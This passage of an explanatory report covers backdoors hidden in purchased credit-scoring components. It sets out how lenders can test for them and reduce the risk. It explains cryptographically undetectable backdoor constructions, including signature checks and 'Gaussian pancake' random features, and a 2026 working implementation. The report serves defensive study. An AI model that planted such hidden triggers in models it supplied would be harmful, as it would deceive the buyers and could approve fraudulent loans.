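A lender would also find it hard to reproduce the conditions of the competition. The teams often had more than a hundred example models with the same architectures as the hidden ones. In a separate experiment with small image networks, 20 examples were enough for an AUC above 0.95. A lender could train 20 small tabular networks, but probably not 20 transaction encoders. Even with examples, many detectors were extremely sensitive to details that a supplier may not disclose, such as the learning rate (a setting that controls how much the weights change at each training step).

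False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors flagged these shortcuts as backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans". Credit data is likely to produce them too, because a single field can dominate a clean model. Such an alarm can still be worth investigating, since applicants could also exploit an accidental shortcut.

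The organisers also ran the detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. This made little difference in a question-answering round, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. In the language-model round, they ran the four best detectors, which had all scored a perfect AUC of 1.00, on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst result was close to guessing. Someone who plans many fraudulent applications could accept a trigger that often fails, so a lender should also test for less reliable triggers.

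### How much an alarm means

Most components are presumably clean, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of components contain a backdoor, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 components, it flags 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. The share of flagged components that are backdoored is

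$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 15\%.$$

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. If it were 0.1%, fewer than 2% of flagged components would be backdoored. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself justify accusing a supplier.

A second test can make the evidence much stronger. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 77% of the components that fail both tests are backdoored. Two tests that react to the same accidental shortcut are not independent, so the second should use a different kind of evidence. For example, a lender could follow an alarm from weight analysis with a comparison against a reference component.

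The most convincing evidence of a hidden trigger is a specific change that produces the same unexpected result when a tester applies it to many new applications, but has little or no effect with a reference component. Such a change shows that the component has a hidden rule, although the rule could still be a mistake.

A lender that has the component's weights can measure the error rates of its own tests. It makes several copies of the component, plants a known harmless trigger in some of them, and has a tester examine them all without knowing which copies contain it. The results apply only to triggers similar to the planted ones.

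### An order of tests

It is best to start with tests that take little effort and are easy to interpret. Each higher level of access to the component allows more tests, in addition to those possible at the level below.

**With an interface only:**

1. Start from a few dozen declined applications and try every permitted value of each field, including blanks. Then try pairs of fields, and combinations of three for the fields an applicant can freely change. If an attacker might want good applicants declined, repeat the search with approved applications.
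2. Run the most surprising cases through a reference component and ask the supplier about large differences.
3. If the interface returns embeddings for images, try a masking test such as BackdoorIDS on a sample, and count the false alarms before using it on live applications.

The vendor's price or request limit may decide how far the search can go. Single fields and the freely changeable ones should come first.

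**With the weights:**

1. Repeat the search on the lender's own machines, where millions of tests cost little.
2. If the supplier adapted a published model, compare the weights with the original.
3. Run trigger reconstruction, once on all fields and once with the most important ones fixed. Compare the size of the result with the sizes for clean components, and ignore any index that depends on having more than two outcomes.
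4. Use weight analysis if the lender can obtain or train enough example models of the same design.
5. Leave pruning until last, because it changes the component. Afterwards, measure accuracy again and repeat the earlier tests.

Activation analysis, pruning and reconstruction by this method all require a neural network. For a component made of decision trees, such as XGBoost, the lender can still use the search and the reference comparison. It can also list the thresholds at which the trees split and look for unusually narrow ranges.

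**With the weights and the training data:**

1. Before the white-box tests, check the data for impossible values, repeated records and rare combinations that nearly always have the same outcome.
2. Run Spectral Signatures for every outcome, and have someone read the highest-scoring records. A separate group of scores may have an innocent cause.
3. Retrain without the suspicious records, using the lender's own code and random numbers. If an unexplained change that used to reverse decisions no longer does so, those records were probably the cause.
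4. Continue with the tests of the delivered weights, because clean training data does not prove that they are clean.

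## What a clean test result proves

When a component passes every test, the lender has reason to trust it more, but how much more depends on whether the tests could have found the backdoor. Take the test from the previous section, which flags 90% of backdoored components and 5% of clean ones, and assume again that 1% of components contain a backdoor. The probability that a component is backdoored even though it passed is

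$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.10}{0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.001}{0.9415} \approx 0.11\%,$$

so passing cuts the risk to about a ninth. Now suppose the test flags backdoored components no more often than clean ones, 5% of the time in both cases. The same calculation gives 1%, the figure the lender started with, and the clean result has proved nothing.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some backdoors, every efficient test gives essentially the same results whether or not the backdoor is present. Their theorems depend on cryptographic assumptions and cover only particular kinds of model.

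### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest supplier runs an agreed training method and delivers a model $M$. A dishonest one runs a different procedure that yields a backdoored model $\tilde M$ and a backdoor key. A tester $A$ examines whichever model arrives and outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

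$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde M) = 1] - \Pr[A(M) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other power as $n$ grows. The number $n$, called the security parameter, sets the scale of the problem, and in practice the input must contain more than $n$ values or bits. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Cryptographers call this property *computational indistinguishability*.

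A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if the inequality holds for every efficient black-box test, and *white-box undetectable* if it also holds for every efficient white-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form of undetectability for testers who see only averages, such as the error rate. A lender that only compares accuracy on past loans is roughly such a tester.

The definition is relative to the honest training method. It does not require $M$ to be a good model, or the method to be one a sensible lender would accept.

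### A backdoor that queries cannot find

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software publishers also use to sign files. The holder of the secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

Here the application itself contains both the message and the signature. Write it as $(v, y, \sigma)$, where $v$ is most of the application, $y$ is one bit that encodes the result the attacker wants, and $\sigma$ is the part that can hold a signature. The backdoored model is

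$$\tilde M(v, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (v, y)\\ M(v, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A tester could see the two models behave differently only by forging a valid signature and submitting it. No efficient tester can do that, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The construction works with any model $M$ and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

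This is one of the designs in which an outsider cannot copy the trigger from examples, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*. A signature is valid only for the details it was made for, so someone who buys an approval from Snoogle cannot adapt it for a friend, and an investigator who has collected a hundred triggered applications still cannot produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with a simpler design that checks applications against a secret pattern. Ordinary applications almost never match the pattern, but someone who sees enough triggered ones can work it out.

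The searches in the previous section would therefore fail against this backdoor, however many field combinations the lender tried. But anyone who can read the model can find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that white-box inspection easily reveals it. In a neural network, the check is an extra path beside the main layers. In preprocessing code, it would be a cryptographic routine applied to an applicant's answers, and a supplier would struggle to give a business reason for it. Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version that fits into four network layers and might look more natural, but they do not prove that it is hidden.

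The signature also needs space in the application. A 256-bit signature, which is short by current standards, carries as much information as 77 decimal digits. An applicant can freely choose few of the digits in a twenty-field form, but a payslip image has room for many signatures. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a document reader that the lender can use only through a vendor's interface.

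### A hidden direction in random features

The second construction is white-box undetectable. The supplier tampers only with the features, and the lender trains its own downstream model, as in the encoder attacks described earlier.

It uses *random Fourier features*, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 so that a simple linear model could fit complicated patterns. The component computes $m$ features from an application $x$:

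$$\varphi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle r_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The expression $\langle r_i, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in $r_i$ are random draws from a normal distribution, and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Nobody trains either of them. The lender trains only the downstream weights $w_i$, and approves the application if

$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

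is positive.

A cosine repeats itself. Adding a whole number to $\langle r_i, x\rangle + b_i$ leaves the feature unchanged, while adding a half reverses its sign. The dishonest supplier exploits this by drawing the weights from a different distribution, one tied to a secret list of changes to the inputs. This list is the backdoor key $k$. For every feature, the weights satisfy

$$\langle r_i, k\rangle \approx q_i + \tfrac12 \quad \text{for some whole number } q_i.$$

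To activate the backdoor, someone adds $k$ to the application, so $T_k(x) = x + k$. Each feature then becomes

$$\varphi_i(x + k) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle r_i, x\rangle + b_i) + 2\pi\langle r_i, k\rangle\bigr) \approx -\varphi_i(x).$$

For example, if $\langle r_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.1$, the feature is 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the total is 3.6 and the feature is −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, the score does too ($u(x + k) \approx -u(x)$), whatever weights the lender has chosen. The decision flips even if the lender uses its own records and any linear training method, including one designed to resist adversarial examples. The exceptions are applications with scores very close to zero, because $\langle r_i, k\rangle$ is only approximately a half more than a whole number. The proof assumes that training leaves a small margin around zero.

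The formula has some consequences for lending that Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss. The key reverses the sign of an applicant's score, so the weakest applicants gain the most, and a strong applicant who used it would be declined. If the lender approves only scores above 0.5, an applicant who scores −2 moves to 2 and gets the loan, but one who scores −0.3 moves to 0.3 and does not.

### Why reading the weights does not help

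In an untampered component, the weight vectors $r_i$ form a round cloud of points. In a tampered one, they lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are obvious along the direction of the key, but along nearly every other direction they blur into an ordinary bell curve, so the average and spread of the weights look right. To see the layers, a tester would have to find the key's direction among an enormous number of possible ones.

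The proof that no efficient tester can do this works backwards from a supposed detector:

1. Suppose someone has an efficient method for telling tampered components from honest ones.
2. Given a batch of weight vectors of unknown origin, they could build a component from them, train a downstream model and run the detector. They could then tell layered weights from ordinary ones.
3. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that anyone who can do this efficiently can also solve certain lattice problems on a quantum computer.

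The theorem assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between any two points of the grid from an unhelpful description of it. Nobody has proved the assumption, but the encryption now replacing older systems to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem being hard. A general detector for this backdoor would therefore threaten that encryption too.

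The guarantee holds even if the supplier reveals the training data and the random numbers it used. It fails once the key is known, and anyone who has both an original application and its triggered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A lender that finds a suspected key this way can compute $\langle r_i, k\rangle$ for each feature and look at the part after the decimal point. These fractions cluster around 0.5 in a tampered component but are spread out in an untampered one, and with hundreds of features the difference is unmistakable.

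### The September 2026 implementation

For four years, this construction existed mainly as a proof. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version built with only standard Python numerical libraries. The researchers, from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, conclude that planting such a backdoor takes ordinary scientific programming skills and no specialised cryptographic tools.

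The main test used 64 inputs, 1,200 features, 6,000 training records and a key that changed 10 of the inputs. Clean accuracy was 0.688 for the backdoored model and 0.684 for a clean one. The real key reversed 87% of predictions, although another run with the same settings gave 83%. According to the theorem, reversal should be nearly certain. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a parameter that controls how close $\langle r_i, k\rangle$ is to a whole number plus one half. After they changed it, the key reversed more than 99% of predictions.

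They then applied six statistical tests. Three examined the component's weights, and three compared the behaviour of the backdoored and clean models:

| Test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the weights follow a normal distribution | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | The same, by another method | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Whether the weights vary unusually in some direction | No outliers |
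| Score distribution | Whether the models' scores are spread in the same way | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | Whether the models give each answer equally often | p = 0.737 |
| Confidence margins | Whether the models' confidence varies in the same way | p = 0.306 |

No test produced a p-value below 0.05, the threshold for counting a difference, either before or after the parameter change. The differences also did not grow when the researchers varied the number of inputs between 64 and 128 and had the key change between 5 and 40 of them.

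This is weaker evidence than six passes might suggest. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models, expecting sensitive tests to detect some difference because independently built models are never identical. The tests detected none, so they may not have been sensitive enough to detect a backdoor either. It would have been better to check them on a cruder backdoor that they should detect. None of the six tests was designed to search for the hidden direction, and nobody tried to expose the backdoor by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

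### What the random key reveals

As a control, Collins and colleagues replaced the real key with a random one, which reversed 48.9% of predictions. They interpret this as chance level and as proof that the backdoor responds specifically to its own key. The gap between 49% and 87% or more supports the claim about the key. But an arbitrary change to the input still reversed about half of the model's decisions, which a lender would not want in a credit model with or without a backdoor.

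The formula for the features explains the result. Consider a random change of length $L$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. Averaged over the random weights, the correlation between a feature's values before and after the change is

$$e^{-2\pi^2L^2}.$$

This is 0.82 for $L = 0.1$, 0.17 for $L = 0.3$ and less than 0.01 for $L = 0.5$. The real key in the main test has length $2\sqrt{10}$, about 6.3. Collins and colleagues do not give the length of the random key, but if it was similar, the features after the change were essentially unrelated to those before it. The new score would then be positive or negative about equally often.

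Nothing in this calculation depends on tampering, so an honest component should be just as unstable. Collins and colleagues do not report the random-key test on a clean model, but they mention that two clean models built from separate random draws make unrelated decisions about individual inputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently do better against this construction than someone who has it.

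It seems that a lender could keep this classifier out without detecting the backdoor, by requiring decisions to remain stable under small changes that should not matter. That requirement would probably rule out both the clean and the backdoored model. A lender might instead shrink the inputs until similar applicants received similar features. But the key's length is fixed on the component's own scale, so adding the key would then require a huge change to the real application, which a range check might well catch. This is an inference from the formula and the published control. None of these papers tested it, and it might not apply to other constructions.

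The inference is compatible with the theorem, because a stability test that rejects both models does not distinguish them. Goldwasser and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no efficient method can certify that an honest model is stable under every change as large as the key. Such a method would never certify a backdoored model, so it would also work as a detector, which the theorem rules out. A lender that insists on such a certificate will therefore have to choose a different kind of component.

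### Backdoors in pretrained classifiers

Random Fourier features are very different from a modern neural network, whose weights come from training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended the theory to finished image classifiers of standard designs. It builds on another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the random weights vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few inputs. Finding that direction is a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which researchers also believe is hard.

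Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average attack success rate ranged from 61% to nearly 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, and a buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice the larger losses. Three existing detectors averaged only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The backdoor is in the final layers, and the encoder is unchanged. A lender that buys an encoder normally trains the final layers itself, so the result matters more to a lender that buys a credit score or a complete classifier.

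The guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that the backdoored model looks like a copy of the original with random noise added to some of its weights, not that it looks like the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the noisy copy is still a clean model because it gives almost the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it. That is a good reply if the detector judges only behaviour. But a lender can ask why the weights contain noise at all, and if the supplier started from a published model, comparing the two files will reveal the change.

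The proof also shows only that a tester's advantage approaches zero as the network grows, not how quickly. Eggen and colleagues built a different backdoor for image classifiers but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks, in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish their backdoored models from ones without a backdoor. If the layer reduces $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, the tester's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring smaller factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, that is 0.1. The backdoor key also has a different effect, letting its holder change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same. In lending, this could hide a change in an application, but it would not by itself turn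 a decline into an approval.

### How far the theory reaches into lending

The theorems are *asymptotic*, meaning they describe what happens as the problem grows, without guaranteeing anything about a particular size. Collins and colleagues compare this with factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers. They chose their sizes for convenience and warn against treating them as cryptographically secure. A loan form with 60 fields is smaller than anything they tested. Lattice-based encryption uses hundreds of dimensions, and existing software can solve problems with only a few dozen. The proof therefore gives an attacker little assurance that a backdoor in a short form would stay hidden. A transaction history with thousands of values is closer to the conditions of the theorem.

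The random-feature backdoor also assumes that inputs can take any value, but the categories on a loan form cannot. Rounding the key to permitted values moves $\langle r_i, k\rangle$ away from the required half. If the key changes ten inputs and each can move only in steps of 0.1 on the component's scale, the typical error is about 0.09, and the backdoor would mostly still work. With steps of 0.5, the error is about 0.46, and the effect disappears. Amounts of money could therefore carry this trigger much more easily than categories or small counts. Integer inputs are not a general defence, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor designed for them.

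The learning method also matters. The credit systems described earlier use decision trees, logistic regression or trained networks. Random Fourier features seem to be rare among lenders, so a supplier that proposed them would have to explain the choice. Kalavasis and colleagues use program obfuscation to hide backdoors in a broader class of networks, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical. It also requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated code, which a lender could refuse to accept.

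None of this proves that trained encoders are safe. No theorem guarantees that a detector exists for them, and the results of 2026 have brought the theory closer to the models people use. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is right if the lender wants a guarantee, but testing is still useful. The theorems prove that some backdoors cannot be found, but most of those in the published experiments came from poisoned data or altered weights and had no proven protection against detection.

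Suppose 10 of 1,000 components contain a backdoor, nine of them ordinary and one undetectable. The test from the start of this section misses an average of about 0.9 ordinary backdoors. It passes the undetectable one 95% of the time, along with about 940 of the 990 clean components. About 0.2% of the components that pass are then backdoored, compared with 1% before testing. A test that caught every ordinary backdoor would lower this share to 0.1%, but no efficient test could lower it further. To reduce the remaining risk, the lender needs measures that work without finding the trigger, such as supplying the random numbers for training or averaging the score over slightly altered copies of an application.

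## Reducing the risk without finding the trigger

A backdoor does harm only if the trigger reaches the component intact and the component's output then determines the lending decision. A lender can intervene at either point, or earlier, while the supplier is training the component, without knowing the trigger. Every measure has drawbacks, and none works against every kind of backdoor.

### Controlling what reaches the component

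Snoogle's customers altered the last digits of the loan amount. An applicant can do this whenever the lender passes a typed value to the component unchanged. If the lender replaces typed values with ones from an employer, a credit bureau or an identity check, the applicant no longer controls their digits. The lender has to pay for each check and wait for the result, and some self-employed applicants have no record to check against. Verification also fails if an employee can edit the application afterwards, or if the verified value comes from a third-party payslip reader with its own backdoor.

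The applicant chooses the amount and the term, so the lender has nothing to verify, but it can round them, for example from 15,037 to 15,000. Rounding to the nearest hundred reduces a field that accepts whole dollars up to 50,000 from 50,000 possible values to about 500. The lender's own code must round the value before the component receives it, and the lender can still pay out the exact sum. The drawback is small, although requests for 15,049 and 15,051 now look 100 dollars apart. Rounding does not protect against a trigger made of ordinary values, such as the in-range trigger of Pleiter and colleagues.

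Dropping fields leaves fewer places for a trigger. Cutting a form from 60 fields to 20 reduces the number of three-field combinations from 34,220 to 1,140. The natural fields to drop are those with little influence on the score, because removing them reduces accuracy only slightly and because they made the better triggers in some of the loan-data experiments. If the component requires a field, the lender can send the same constant for everybody, then measure accuracy again in case the component handles the constant badly. A trigger that uses only the remaining fields still works. Transaction histories are harder to trim, because an applicant can put a trigger in the free-text descriptions, but those descriptions also contain much of the information that makes the encoder worth buying.

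### Averaging over altered copies

Smoothing is a way to blunt small changes that get through. The lender makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to the numbers in each, scores them all and averages the scores:

$$\tilde s(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x+z)\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved two things about this average. If two applications differ by much less than $\sigma$, their averaged scores are nearly equal, whatever the supplier did to the model. And if the true relationship between applications and outcomes is itself smooth, the averaged model is almost as accurate as the original, with a loss that grows as $\sigma$ grows. A lender that doubts the smoothness assumption can measure the loss on its own records.

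How much noise is enough follows from a standard calculation. For scores between 0 and 1, a change of size $\delta$ can move the averaged score by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the lender adds noise of $500 to the loan amount. A trigger that alters the amount by $50 can then move the score by at most 0.04. One that alters it by $500 could move it by up to 0.38, and one that alters it by $1,000 by up to 0.68. So the noise has to exceed the trigger's size by a wide margin. Small changes to many fields also add up: 25 fields, each altered by a tenth of its noise, together count as half of $\sigma$ and allow a shift of up to 0.20.

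The lender does not know the trigger's size, and a supplier that knows $\sigma$ can design a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their signature backdoor can be adapted to survive noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable a backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary applications. A lender should therefore keep its noise level secret from the supplier and rely on verification to catch the large changes that smoothing misses.

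Even with 100 copies, the average can be off by about 0.05 through chance alone, and a vendor that charges per request will charge for each copy. The lender also has to store the noise it used, or it cannot reproduce a decision. This kind of noise does not suit categories such as employment type.

A trial by Tajalli and colleagues suggests how much noise can reduce accuracy on tabular data. They replaced a random quarter of the fields in every test record with new values. On the census data, the SAINT model's accuracy fell from about 86% to 70%, below the 76% achieved by giving every record the more common answer. The CatBack trigger still succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers did not average over copies, and their description does not say whether they added the trigger before or after the noise. If they added it after, the noise could not have altered the trigger.

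### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Smoothing limits what a small change can achieve, but it relies on the component handling similar applications correctly. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud model containing a secret whitelist of people whose filings it always passes. In lending, a component could favour one applicant's file and everything close to it, as in the experiments of Ji and colleagues. Noisy copies of that file would all be favoured in the same way, so their average would be just as wrong.

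Their alternative is to question the model about random cases from the whole population and work out the applicant's result from the answers. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

$$(x + u) + (y - u).$$

This takes three calls, so all three are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats the calculation with fresh random numbers and takes the most frequent answer, the errors almost disappear, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

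The guarantees place no restriction on the supplied model, which can be a neural network of any design. The lender needs only to be able to query it and to confirm that it is accurate on average. The restriction is on the true relationship between inputs and outcomes:

| True relationship | What the method produces | How errors grow |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a "Fourier-heavy" yes/no rule, which includes shallow decision trees | A complete clean model | Little, but the supplied model must start out almost perfect |
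| Close to linear | A clean prediction for one application | In proportion to the number of inputs $n$ |
| Close to a polynomial of degree $d$ | A clean prediction for one application | Roughly as $(nd^2)^d$ |

Any rule on yes/no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs, coded as 1 and −1. The rule is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least $\tau$ in size. An accurate model must contain every product that has a nonzero weight in the rule, even if the model also has a backdoor, so the method queries the model to list these products. It then estimates their weights from the lender's own records, which the supplier did not control.

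For linear relationships, the method draws a random line through the application and queries the model at two random points on it. It extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer for the application itself, repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. Someone who corrupted the model around one applicant gains nothing, because most of the queries are far from that applicant.

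None of these results yet covers a credit decision. All three assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed, so that every combination of values is equally likely, but in loan applications incomes cluster and fields depend on each other. The accuracy requirements are also severe. For decision trees only two levels deep, $\tau$ is 1/2, and the theorem allows an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or 0.17%. The loan models tested by Pleiter and colleagues were wrong about a third of the time, and no model could predict repayment that accurately. In the basic linear version, a clean prediction accurate to 0.05 on a form with 20 inputs requires a supplied model accurate to 0.000125 on most applications. A second version allows larger errors if the noise in the true outcomes is harmless. But if the relationship is truly linear, a lender with a few thousand past loans could fit its own model.

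Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) also show that, without assumptions about the data, cleaning a supplied model cannot take substantially fewer resources than training a new one. They describe related work by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), which also found that defence is possible in some cases but not in others when the defender can look inside the model. They present their own results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

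### Controlling the training

The random-feature backdoor in the previous section tampers only with the random numbers, so a lender can prevent it by making sure the numbers are genuinely random. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues lists three ways to do this: the lender supplies the numbers itself, the supplier proves that it drew them properly, or several parties generate them together using a method that works as long as one of them is honest.

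In a simple two-party version of the joint method, the supplier picks a number and sends the lender a hash of it, which commits the supplier to the number without revealing it. The lender then announces its own number, the supplier reveals the first one, and they combine the two, so neither party can choose the result. A vendor that trains one encoder for fifty lenders cannot use a separate set of random numbers for each, but all fifty could take part in one such draw.

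The supplier must also use the random numbers it was given. With verified training, it attaches a cryptographic proof that the delivered weights came from the agreed algorithm, data and random numbers. The lender can check this proof with far less computation than training would take. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more computation than the training itself.

A valid proof shows only that training followed the agreed procedure. If the agreed data contains poisoned records, following that procedure will produce a backdoored model with a valid proof. Verified training therefore suits a lender that has its own data and specification and is only renting computers. Most lenders that buy an encoder are paying for the supplier's data and expertise, and have no specification of their own to hold the supplier to. Goldwasser and colleagues regard that case as considerably harder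 and leave it open.

### Retraining and the network that never changes

A lender with the weights might hope that further training will wear a backdoor away. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss $\ell$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(w)$ measures how the loss responds to a slight change in each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradient is zero, the weights don't change.

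Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one with the same outputs and a gradient that is always zero. The new network consists of three copies of the original and a final unit that takes their majority vote. If all three copies vote to approve, changing any single weight can change only one copy's vote, which still leaves a majority for approval. Because no single weight affects the output, gradient descent never changes the network, whatever data or loss function the lender uses. The new network is about three times as large as the original and has one extra layer.

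A lender would quickly notice this version because the loss would not fall during fine-tuning, the weights would not change, and the model graph would show three copies of the same network. The signature backdoor is harder to notice. Its signature check fails on every ordinary application, so in most natural designs that part of the network gets zero gradient while the rest learns normally. The loss would fall as expected, and the backdoor would remain. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would show a block of unchanged weights, but networks without a backdoor can also contain units that the lender's data never activates.

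Evidence from trained tabular models is mixed. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the population and then fully retrained the models. In a quarter of the columns, they replaced categories with the rarest value and shifted and stretched the numerical fields. They did this to all the test records and a random quarter of the training records.

| Data | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after |
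|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | TabNet | 97.1% | 19.4% | 85.2% |
| Census income | SAINT | 93.4% | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| Forest cover | TabNet | 100.0% | 24.3% | 92.2% |
| Forest cover | SAINT | 100.0% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Retraining nearly disabled the trigger in TabNet but left it working in SAINT, where its success rate on the census data rose. Clean accuracy was similar in both models, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference. Tajalli and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining as a possible way to remove triggers over time, but they acknowledge that the effect depends heavily on the model.

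Retraining may work better for a careful lender than it did in the trial. The paper does not mention removing the poisoned records before retraining, and if they were still there, SAINT could have learned the trigger again. A lender can avoid this problem by retraining the component, not just the downstream model, on records it collected itself.

### A second opinion

The surest way for a lender to avoid a backdoor in a bought component is to build its own features instead. It could use a smaller set, such as verified income, existing debt and missed payments, and accept a less accurate model. Nubank improved AUC by 1.25% with transaction embeddings, which gives a rough idea of the possible loss. In-house code could still contain a backdoor, added by an insider or through an outside library.

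A lender that wants the extra accuracy can buy components from two independent suppliers, fit a downstream model to each, and have a person review applications on which the two models seriously disagree. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month and approves those with an estimated repayment probability of at least 0.5. The figures below are invented, and a lender would have to measure its own.

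| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Both models approve | 6,200 |
| Both models decline | 2,800 |
| Only model A approves | 500 |
| Only model B approves | 500 |

Reviewing all 1,000 disagreements at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees. The lender could review only the disagreements in which the scores differ by more than 0.2, and settle the others by averaging the two scores. If that leaves 240 cases, the reviews would take 80 hours, or about half of one employee's time.

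Now suppose component A has the backdoor from the earlier worked example, where the trigger raised a weak applicant's score from 0.35 to 0.92. If model B still gives 0.35, the gap is 0.57 and the application goes to review. For automatic approval, the gap must be 0.2 or less and the average must be at least 0.5, so model B has to score the applicant at 0.4 or higher, whatever score A gives. The rule stops the backdoor from getting the weakest applicants approved automatically, but borderline ones can still get through.

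A triggered application looks plausible, so a useful review would recheck the income and documents and then decide without the disputed score. If the reviewer trusts the higher score, the backdoor still works. The rule also fails if both suppliers built on the same tampered public model. The lender also has to keep paying for two components. A simple in-house model can serve as model B at lower cost, but it will probably disagree more often.

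### Limits on one component's influence

A lender can also cap how far any component moves the score. Let $a$ be the part of the score that comes from the lender's own features and $v$ the part that comes from the component, both on the scale used before the logistic formula turns them into a probability. With a cap of 1, the lender calculates

$$u = a + \min(\max(v, -1),\, 1), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

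An applicant with $a = -1.2$ scores 0.23 on the lender's own features alone. If a trigger makes the component contribute 3.5, the score rises to 0.91 without a cap, and the lender approves. With a cap of 1, the score rises only to 0.45, and the lender declines. An applicant with $a = -0.6$ would still be approved, because the capped contribution raises their score from 0.35 to 0.60. A cap of 1 means that a trigger can win approval only for people who score at least 0.27 on the lender's own features. Halving the cap raises that minimum to 0.38. The lower limit of −1 gives good applicants similar protection against a trigger meant to have them declined.

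The cap also limits components that have no hidden trigger. It will hurt applicants with little credit history but healthy bank transactions, because they depend most on what the component adds. The lender should train the downstream model with the cap in place and compare its AUC with that of an uncapped model to measure how much predictive performance is lost.

A cap works only if the lender can separate the two parts of the score. A tree model that mixes all the features does not allow this, so the lender would have to fit one model to its own features and another to the component's, then add the results. If nearly all the features come from the component, $a$ contains too little information to be a useful anchor. The cap should also apply to all of a supplier's components combined, since two components each capped at 1 could together move the score by 2.

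For the borderline applicants who remain, the lender can limit the money at stake. It might lend no more than $5,000 to any applicant it would have declined using only its own features, and approve at most 100 such loans a month without review. A trigger in the component could then cause at most $500,000 a month in automatically approved loans that the lender would otherwise have refused.

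## Monitoring decisions and investigating a suspected trigger

Someone who uses a trigger has to put it in a real application, so it passes through the lender's systems. Whether anyone can find it later depends on which records the lender has kept.

### What to keep

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
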